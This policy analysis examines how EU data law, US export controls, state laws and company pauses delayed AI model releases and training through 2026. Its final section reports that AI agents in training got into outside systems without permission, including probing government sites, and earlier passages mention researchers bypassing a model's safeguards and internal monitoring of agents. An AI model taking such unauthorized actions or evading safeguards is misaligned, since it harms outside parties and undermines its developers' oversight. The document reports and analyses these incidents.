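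GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to more aggressive enforcement there and to slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. For example, Google released its chatbot Bard in the US and the UK on March 21, 2023, but in the EU only on July 13. In June, the Irish regulator said Google had not supplied enough information for an EU launch. However, the July release also added more than 40 languages, which British users needed far less than Germans or Italians did, so translation work may explain some of the difference between the EU and the UK.

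Images, audio and live video met more obstacles than text, according to GovAI. Faces and voices can identify people directly, and they are harder to remove from training data than names. The GDPR also gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. Live cameras also record bystanders who have not consented.

OpenAI has also released features later in the EU than in the United States. Its Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT, reached paying American users in late September 2024. OpenAI announced it for the EU on October 22, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). A feature that lets users show ChatGPT their surroundings reached Americans in December 2024 and EU users the following year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*. Both features were additions to a chatbot that Europeans already had.

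### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale for training, had told people too little about this collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding an age check, clearer information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These were changes to its website and procedures, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model.

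Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the suspension to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries, a method called difference-in-differences. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains much of the recovery.

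A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found more mixed results. Kreitmeir and Raschky now had daily data on more than 36,000 users and separated them by experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The sharp fall in the earlier paper is therefore a weak basis for estimating how much harm a ban does. Both versions measure how people worked without a tool they had been using, in a month when it was much less capable than it is today, and not whether OpenAI's own research slowed down.

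### Meta AI's 18 months to the EU

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. By June 2024, it was preparing to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU because its European headquarters are in Dublin, asked it to wait. Meta did, but Taylor Wessing reports that it complained that the regulator's requests were hindering the training of its language model. Meta also postponed the assistant's European launch, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product.

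A month later, Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU. BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns* reports that Meta still planned to release the text-only version of Llama 3 there. A Commission spokesman replied that any company could offer services in Europe if it complied with the law.

Meta resumed its training plans in the UK in September 2024, after talks with the British regulator, and launched its assistant, Meta AI, there in October. The EU launch followed in March 2025, 18 months after the American one, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta began training on EU users' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator had reviewed its revised plans.

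Regulation clearly played a part, but it doesn't explain all 18 months. The Irish request came about nine months after the US launch, so it can account for at most the second half of the wait. Meta had said it was waiting because it lacked EU users' data, but in March 2025 it said it had not used that data to train the models behind the European version. The regulator had objected to the use of the posts, and Meta had decided to hold back the assistant as well.

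In this case, European law also affected training itself. For about 11 months, Meta could not use EU users' posts as training data. It kept releasing new models elsewhere, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The missing posts may have made these models slightly worse at European languages and topics, or made no difference. Any loss would have been the same for American users, so comparing release dates in the two regions would not reveal it.

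### Delays that affect every market

The company in the earlier example finishes a model in month 6 and normally releases it in month 8. If European regulators need 3 months to review how the product handles users' data, Americans get the model in month 8 and Europeans in month 11. If European law instead requires the company to clean its training data before training begins, which also takes 3 months, the company finishes the model in month 9 and releases it everywhere in month 11. Europeans wait until month 11 in both cases. GovAI's method would record a delay only for the product review, although only the data cleaning slows development.

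Companies are more likely to build one version for all markets when a rule affects training. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that a company can cheaply produce separate European and non-European versions if it can comply by switching off a feature or adjusting a finished model. When it has to change the training itself, producing two versions means paying for much of the work twice, so it has a strong reason to sell the compliant version everywhere. A comparison of regions will therefore tend to find delays from rules on products and miss delays from rules on training.

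The recent fall in regional delays could have the same explanation. A company with a mature compliance department can do its European legal work before the American launch. If that work finishes before the safety tests, it doesn't delay the launch. If it takes longer, the company may postpone the launch everywhere, which eliminates the regional delay but increases release lag. GovAI's dates can't distinguish these two cases, but staff-access dates like those METR obtained from Anthropic could.

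Lost sales in Europe could also slow later training by leaving a developer with less money for chips. This effect was probably small for Claude 3 Opus, since Anthropic could sell access through its API throughout the 71 days. A developer loses more sales when its assistant stays out of the EU for 18 months, but Meta earned most of its money from advertising and did not depend on Meta AI to pay for its chips.

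### How far to trust the companies' reasons

GovAI had to infer the causes of delays from public information, much of which comes from the companies themselves. Meta was arguing for looser rules at the time. It joined 58 other companies in an open letter warning that inconsistent regulation would leave Europe behind in AI, according to *Meta delays AI launch in UK and EU amid regulatory uncertainty*. A company seeking looser rules benefits from blaming regulators for a late product, particularly if the product wasn't ready. Meta's high rates in GovAI's data could reflect its use of personal posts for training, its lobbying strategy or both.

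Companies can also have reasons to hide legal problems. Admitting that a product might break the GDPR invites an investigation, so some delays with no stated cause may be due to regulation. Companies' explanations could therefore make regulation look more or less responsible for delays than it is, and nobody knows which error is more common.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what companies say. Regulators confirmed their actions against ChatGPT, Bard and Meta's training plans. Language support can't easily explain delays in the UK, where the American version already works. Limited computing power would not explain why images and audio faced more legal obstacles than text. Data protection law therefore probably caused a substantial share of the delays, although this evidence can't confirm the figure of 56.

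GovAI covered four large American developers but not Apple. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, for the late arrival of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Including Apple would have given that law a larger role in the findings.

In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, thinks policymakers should consider delays to model access as one factor when deciding whether to keep a rule. The European Parliament is considering changes to the data rules that would make AI development easier, but Markeviciute writes that a parallel review of copyright law could create new obstacles.

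### Since AI Act enforcement began

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers must document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

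GovAI's data end in May, so the evidence since August comes from individual launches. OpenAI's main new models arrived in ChatGPT without a regional delay. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a worldwide rollout of GPT-6 to paying users on October 7 and to free users from the next day. But two personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, arrived late.

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, but excluded subscribers to its Pro plan in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It gave no reason in the release notes. Kurfürst (2026) reports in *ChatGPT do Evropy na moment pustilo úžasnou funkci* that dots appeared in European accounts by mistake for a few hours on November 13. OpenAI opened them to Europeans on December 2, although Schock (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dots* that only Americans could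 buy things through ChatGPT's wallet. Meta's agent, Muse, reached the US on September 8 and the EU on December 7. It reached the UK two weeks before the EU, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*.

| Product | US launch | Wait in the UK | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 21, 2023 | None | 114 days |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | About 12 months | About 18 months |
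| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 4, 2024 | None | 71 days |
| Muse | September 8, 2026 | About 76 days | 90 days |
| Dots, for individual Pro users | September 29, 2026 | 64 days | 64 days |
| GPT-6 in ChatGPT | October 7, 2026 | None | None |

The waits for Muse and dots are about as long as the EU's waits for Bard and Claude 3 Opus. But Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that companies with Business Premium accounts could use dots everywhere from the start. OpenAI was therefore supplying GPT-6 Astra, which runs dots, to European customers while it kept individual Pro subscribers waiting for the agent.

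That makes the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models an unlikely cause, since they apply to the model whichever plan the customer has. They also don't apply in the UK or Switzerland, where Pro subscribers waited just as long, although OpenAI may have treated Europe as a single launch region. Muse also came late to the UK.

Data protection law fits the facts better. An agent that reads someone's email also handles information about everyone who writes to that person. A business that uses such a service usually carries the main legal responsibility for the data, but OpenAI carries it when an individual subscribes. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes how Meta's EU version of Muse lets users choose separately which accounts the agent can read and whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models. But neither company has said that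 privacy law caused the wait, and payment systems, consumer law or limited computing power may have contributed.

On August 31, the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits. These duties begin four months after designation, so they weren't yet binding when dots reached Europe, though OpenAI may already have been preparing for them.

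There is also direct evidence that companies don't hold back models until they have met every AI Act requirement. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for the required summaries of training data. It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, an omission that may be legitimate if Sol is only a variant of Luna. Most of the summaries the lab graded were too vague to be useful. The summary requirement doesn't delay a release when the developer sells the model before publishing the summary.

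Stricter enforcement could change this. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

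## The United States in 2026: testing, state laws and the withdrawal of Claude Fable

Most regulatory delays in Europe came from data protection law, but in the United States in 2026 they came from concern about hacking. The federal government had begun the year trying to reduce AI regulation, and an executive order of December 2025 had created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the administration's growing concern to April, when Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The table lists the main steps up to July and the part of a model's life each affected.

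| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acted | Legal power | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | SB 53 takes effect | California | State law | Reporting on releases and internal use |
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations | Anthropic | None needed | Release |
| May 5 | Three more developers agree to government testing | Commerce Department and the developers | Voluntary agreements | Testing before release |
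| June 2 | Order creates a framework for early government access to models | The president | Executive order, with voluntary participation | Testing before release |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale | Anthropic | None needed | Release |
| June 12 | Foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Export controls | Release and internal use |
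| June 24–25 | News emerges that OpenAI will limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Two White House offices, then OpenAI | None, a request | Release |
| June 26 | Some organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff regain Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export controls | Release and internal use |
| June 30 | Controls end, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Export controls | Release and internal use |

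### Mythos and federal testing

Mythos Preview could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and instead gave it to selected security researchers and organisations through Project Glasswing, which later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). No law required Anthropic to restrict the model. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts that in March the government had been pressing Anthropic to loosen its safeguards for military use, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused.

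Mythos alarmed national security officials. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", and compared the process to drug approval. The order President Trump issued on June 2 was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models before release.

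The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, was already testing some models. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on May 5 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

A voluntary test delays a release only if the company waits for the result. Government testers can often work at the same time as the company's own, as they did with Fable 5. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. If Anthropic would have spent those weeks testing anyway, government testing added little or no delay.

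Preparing safeguards can still slow other work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company moved people from various teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Some of those people might otherwise have been improving the next model. In the same post, published the day before Fable's return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, technical staff to help its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Staff and chips used for this work are unavailable for development, even if no launch is delayed.

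### The withdrawal of Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report cited by 9to5Mac.

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department suspended access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable a message every minute to see when access would end, got the first error at 9:59 pm, less than five hours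 after the letter arrived.

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology with both civilian and military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Lawfare explains that such a letter avoids the public consultation a new regulation would need. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog confirms from the published text that Anthropic's letter was an "is informed" letter.

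Lawyers disagree about whether export controls cover a chatbot. A foreign customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Export control specialists told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations do not control such remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law. On June 18, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked how it evaluates models, so that other developers would know whether to expect the same treatment.

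The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but it reports that CAISI's researchers also judged the safeguards extremely strong, both before and after it changed them.

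The change was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On June 26 Commerce let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. Fable 5 returned on July 1, between 18 and 19 days after its withdrawal.

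The government order clearly delayed public access, but its effect on development was probably much smaller. It didn't restrict training runs. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to both models for at least two weeks, but they could still use older models, and their American colleagues could legally keep using the new ones. Gould and Bostock's 37-day estimate for a 14-day wait greatly overstates the likely effect here, because it applied the wait to every new system and to all research use.

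The withdrawal also cost Anthropic sales. If a developer has about four months to recover its training costs before competitors catch up, Fable was unavailable for about 15 percent of that time. Some customers presumably used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which would have reduced the lost revenue. One interruption of this length is unlikely to have changed how many chips Anthropic ordered, but a developer that expects repeated withdrawal orders has more reason to be cautious about buying chips.

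### A request to OpenAI

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a June 24 meeting that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The offices wanted to approve the partners while the administration worked out how to test new models.

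Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. That is hard to reconcile with Axios's earlier report that officials had tried to stop Fable, unless that attempt took a different form. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but Altman was speaking 12 days after Commerce had taken a competitor's best model off the market. He called the limited preview the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

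The restriction was fairly short. By August 21, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) had compared GPT-5.6 with Fable 5 as the leading closed models, and OpenAI was earning money from GPT-5.6. The public therefore seems to have waited less than two months after the limited preview. How much of that wait the government caused depends on what OpenAI would have done without the request. OpenAI might have chosen a limited release anyway, as Anthropic had on its own for Mythos.

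### What California and New York require

The state laws are more formal than the federal requests but much less likely to delay a release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would slightly exceed.

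A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model, but it doesn't need the state's approval to release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models.

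New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California's deadlines vary with severity. Both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea before their laws were final. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

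The New York law can't have directly delayed a release in 2026, although companies may have started preparing for it. SB 53 could delay a release if a developer finished a model before finishing the report the law requires. That delay should be short for the largest companies, which were already publishing safety frameworks and test results. CSIS argues that the state bills that became law were the moderate ones that matched industry practice. The year's best-documented release delays, those of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, have other explanations.

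SB 53 could matter more through companies' own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with certain hacking abilities until the model's safeguards meet a set standard. If a model has those abilities and its safeguards fall short, the company has to wait or risk a penalty. An observer could reasonably attribute the delay to either the company's policy or state law.

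California nearly regulated training. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to put safety measures in place before they began training a covered model, including the ability to shut it down completely. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation, which could delay a release if the evaluation has to be finished first and takes longer than the company's own testing.

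### Patel's claim that politics slowed releases

In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that politics had become a new limit on AI progress. Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of his remarks, *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* (August 19), reports his view that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models more slowly but still using their newest ones to build the next generation, so the gap between internal and public models was growing. He also complained that the companies had added overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators.

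Patel went further six days later in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), saying that regulation the companies had themselves supported was slowing them much more than it slowed Chinese open-weight developers. Patel gave three examples: OpenAI had not released a model called Astra, OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks, and Anthropic had not released "Model 2", widely believed to be the next Mythos.

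Figures from Patel's own firm don't show a long-term slowdown in releases. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the current period, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5. The average was 120 days in the previous period and 213 in the one before. But the latest figure covers less than a year, so a slowdown that began in June might not show up in it. The figure also depends on which launches the firm counted.

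The time between training and release is a better test. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023, so long waits are not new. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume, the public got Fable 114 days later, about half as long as the wait for GPT-4.

Patel's claim that companies kept building on unreleased models is better supported, at least for Anthropic. METR's measurements show that Anthropic's internal models were improving faster than before, and in 2026 they were on average about two months ahead of its public ones. The evidence for OpenAI is less clear. Patel said on August 25 that even OpenAI's own staff did not have wide access to Astra, which doesn't fit the earlier account of companies freely using their newest models. A model that few employees can use contributes less to building its successor, so that delay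 slows development as well as release.

Patel's three examples provide little evidence that politics was the cause. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, links OpenAI's two-week training pause to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, not to a government order. Anthropic discussed Model 2 in an August risk report, which SiliconANGLE said also raised new concerns about alignment, or whether its models do what people intend. Patel identified no order that prevented Astra's release. GPT-6 Astra, presumably the same model, was running OpenAI's agents for American customers by September 29, five weeks after the interview.

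The complaint about classifiers has more support. Anthropic admits that it set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests, and that the new classifier it trained with the government blocks more. When a request is blocked, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Patel said this prevented customers from using Fable to make AI systems run more efficiently. A study of release dates would miss this restriction, since it would record Fable as available from June 9, apart from the interruption. But Anthropic had chosen strict classifiers before Commerce intervened, so government pressure explains only part of the restriction.

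Patel also described how holding back models could eventually slow training. Computing power costs a developer roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. At that level it can pay $25 million a megawatt for extra capacity and still make a profit. If its public models fell behind and it earned only $20 million, it would lose money at that price. Competitors could then outbid it for the chips it needed to train the next model.

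In the same interview, Patel mentioned rules that would affect training more directly. He said New York was banning data centres, Texas had moratoriums, and Ohio was trying to make data centre owners pay nearby residents' property taxes. He expected such measures to reduce the supply of computing power and raise its price. That would happen only once the blocked data centres would have opened, so these measures can't be why a finished model stayed private in August 2026.

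### Separating government pressure from other causes

The government's role is clearest in Fable's withdrawal. Anthropic had already released the model, objected to the order, and resumed sales the day after Commerce lifted the controls. Without the order, customers would almost certainly have had access to Fable for those 18 or 19 days.

Caution best explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Through Glasswing, it gave priority to people who defend software and critical infrastructure, as a company worried about hacking would. If Anthropic had mainly lacked chips, it could have sold limited access to the highest bidders. Its caution may also have been good business, because a major attack using Mythos would have hurt the company and made regulation more likely.

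Commercial motives are harder to detect in the other cases. Patel suggested that a developer might keep its best model to itself partly to preserve its lead. Patel also inferred from Anthropic's slower revenue growth that the company was giving a rising share of new computing power to research. A company that plans to shift computing power to research has less reason to release an expensive model quickly, and can truthfully cite safety while benefiting from the delay.

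A shortage of chips may have limited access too. When Fable returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, and then had to buy credits. Anthropic may have set these limits because it lacked the chips to serve everyone, or because it wanted to charge more for its best model. Either way, the limits applied to a model already on sale, so they aren't evidence that a shortage delayed any launch.

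The public record doesn't show which of these causes applied to Astra and Model 2. Political pressure may have played a part even without an order, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after only a request. To learn more, an investigator would need the companies' planned launch dates, the reasons they recorded when those dates changed, and their correspondence with officials. If a company postponed a launch before officials contacted it, that would point to caution, business reasons or chip supply.

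### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported the request, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). This is a rare case of a government trying to restrict AI companies' research rather than the sale or use of a finished model.

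Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. On December 5 they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

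Restricting access to the findings delays their publication but does not stop further discoveries. A pause would have stopped the companies' own work in this one field, but they could still have trained new models and done other research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

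## Training paused or postponed by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed some model training in 2026, though no government ordered them to. They mostly did so after AI agents in training or testing got into outside systems without permission, or after tests suggested that a new model was dangerously good at hacking or didn't reliably do what people intended. Most government measures in Europe and the United States delayed products rather than training. Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a longer version of one of the companies' training delays.

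### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Right after the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

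Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the training and testing of Astra, its next major model. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work did too. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in its post.

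The pause may not have been entirely voluntary. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level. Breaking the commitment could have brought a penalty under California's SB 53. But there is no sign of a federal order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

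OpenAI's new safeguards could still slow training now that it has resumed. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, which means running a trained model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17 percent less inference. Over a year, this could slow reinforcement learning more than the two-week pause did, since two weeks are only 4 percent of a year, unless OpenAI adds chips or reduces the computing that monitoring needs. The company also expects staff to stop any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

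### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped one training run after an incident on September 20. It later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer had proved insufficient.

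OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt probably lasted only about six days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI decided on it a few hours after an announcement on Friday, September 25.

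OpenAI's wording also leaves the scope of the halt unclear. The phrase "with tool-use" might describe only inference, or training and evaluation as well. If it describes all three, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while learning to predict text. The halt also didn't apply to everything OpenAI sold. On September 29 the company launched dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and use tools, so it must have limited the halt either to newer models or to work inside the company.

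In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision was about a release, and customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Its effect on development depends on how much of the earlier work OpenAI could reuse. If both versions came from the same pretrained model, OpenAI had to redo only some of the later training.

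OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not published an estimate of how much its pauses delayed later models.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer, keeping unreleased models out of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. It also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

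Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers security and safeguard work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Such moves can slow development even when every training run starts on time, because the people who would have improved the next run are doing other work. Any slowdown was probably small compared with the wider acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated in October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

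On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which lengthens release lag but doesn't itself delay training.

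Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). During those days, staff can still use the new model for safety work and older models for capabilities research. Anthropic calls the measure an experiment.

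Outsiders can't easily tell how much the postponement changed Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic's earlier training schedule and records of chip use would show how much its plans changed, but neither is public.

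### From a pause to a later capability

Starting a pretraining run six weeks late doesn't delay AI capabilities by six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates the actual delay with a simulation in which better AI systems speed up AI research, which then produces better systems sooner. The group compares when AI reaches a given milestone with and without a late start. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the group reports the median.

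A much simpler calculation shows how the loop works. Suppose researchers progress at speed *s*₁ with their current AI system and would progress at speed *s*₂ with the next one. If they have to wait *w* days before using the new system, they finish the one after it later by:

*w* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂) days

Suppose each new system makes research 25 percent faster than the last, so *s*₁/*s*₂ is 0.8. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old system do as much as they would have done in 11.2 days with the new one, and therefore lose 2.8 days. Each new system brings another 14-day wait, so the total delay reaches 14 days after five systems and 28 after ten. The speed-up and the number of systems are invented, and the formula applies only if each wait ends before the next system is ready.

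Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period kept throughout | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
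|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay is longer for white-collar work because that milestone comes later, after more waits. Gould and Bostock's somewhat longer delays for superintelligence fit this pattern, but they come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

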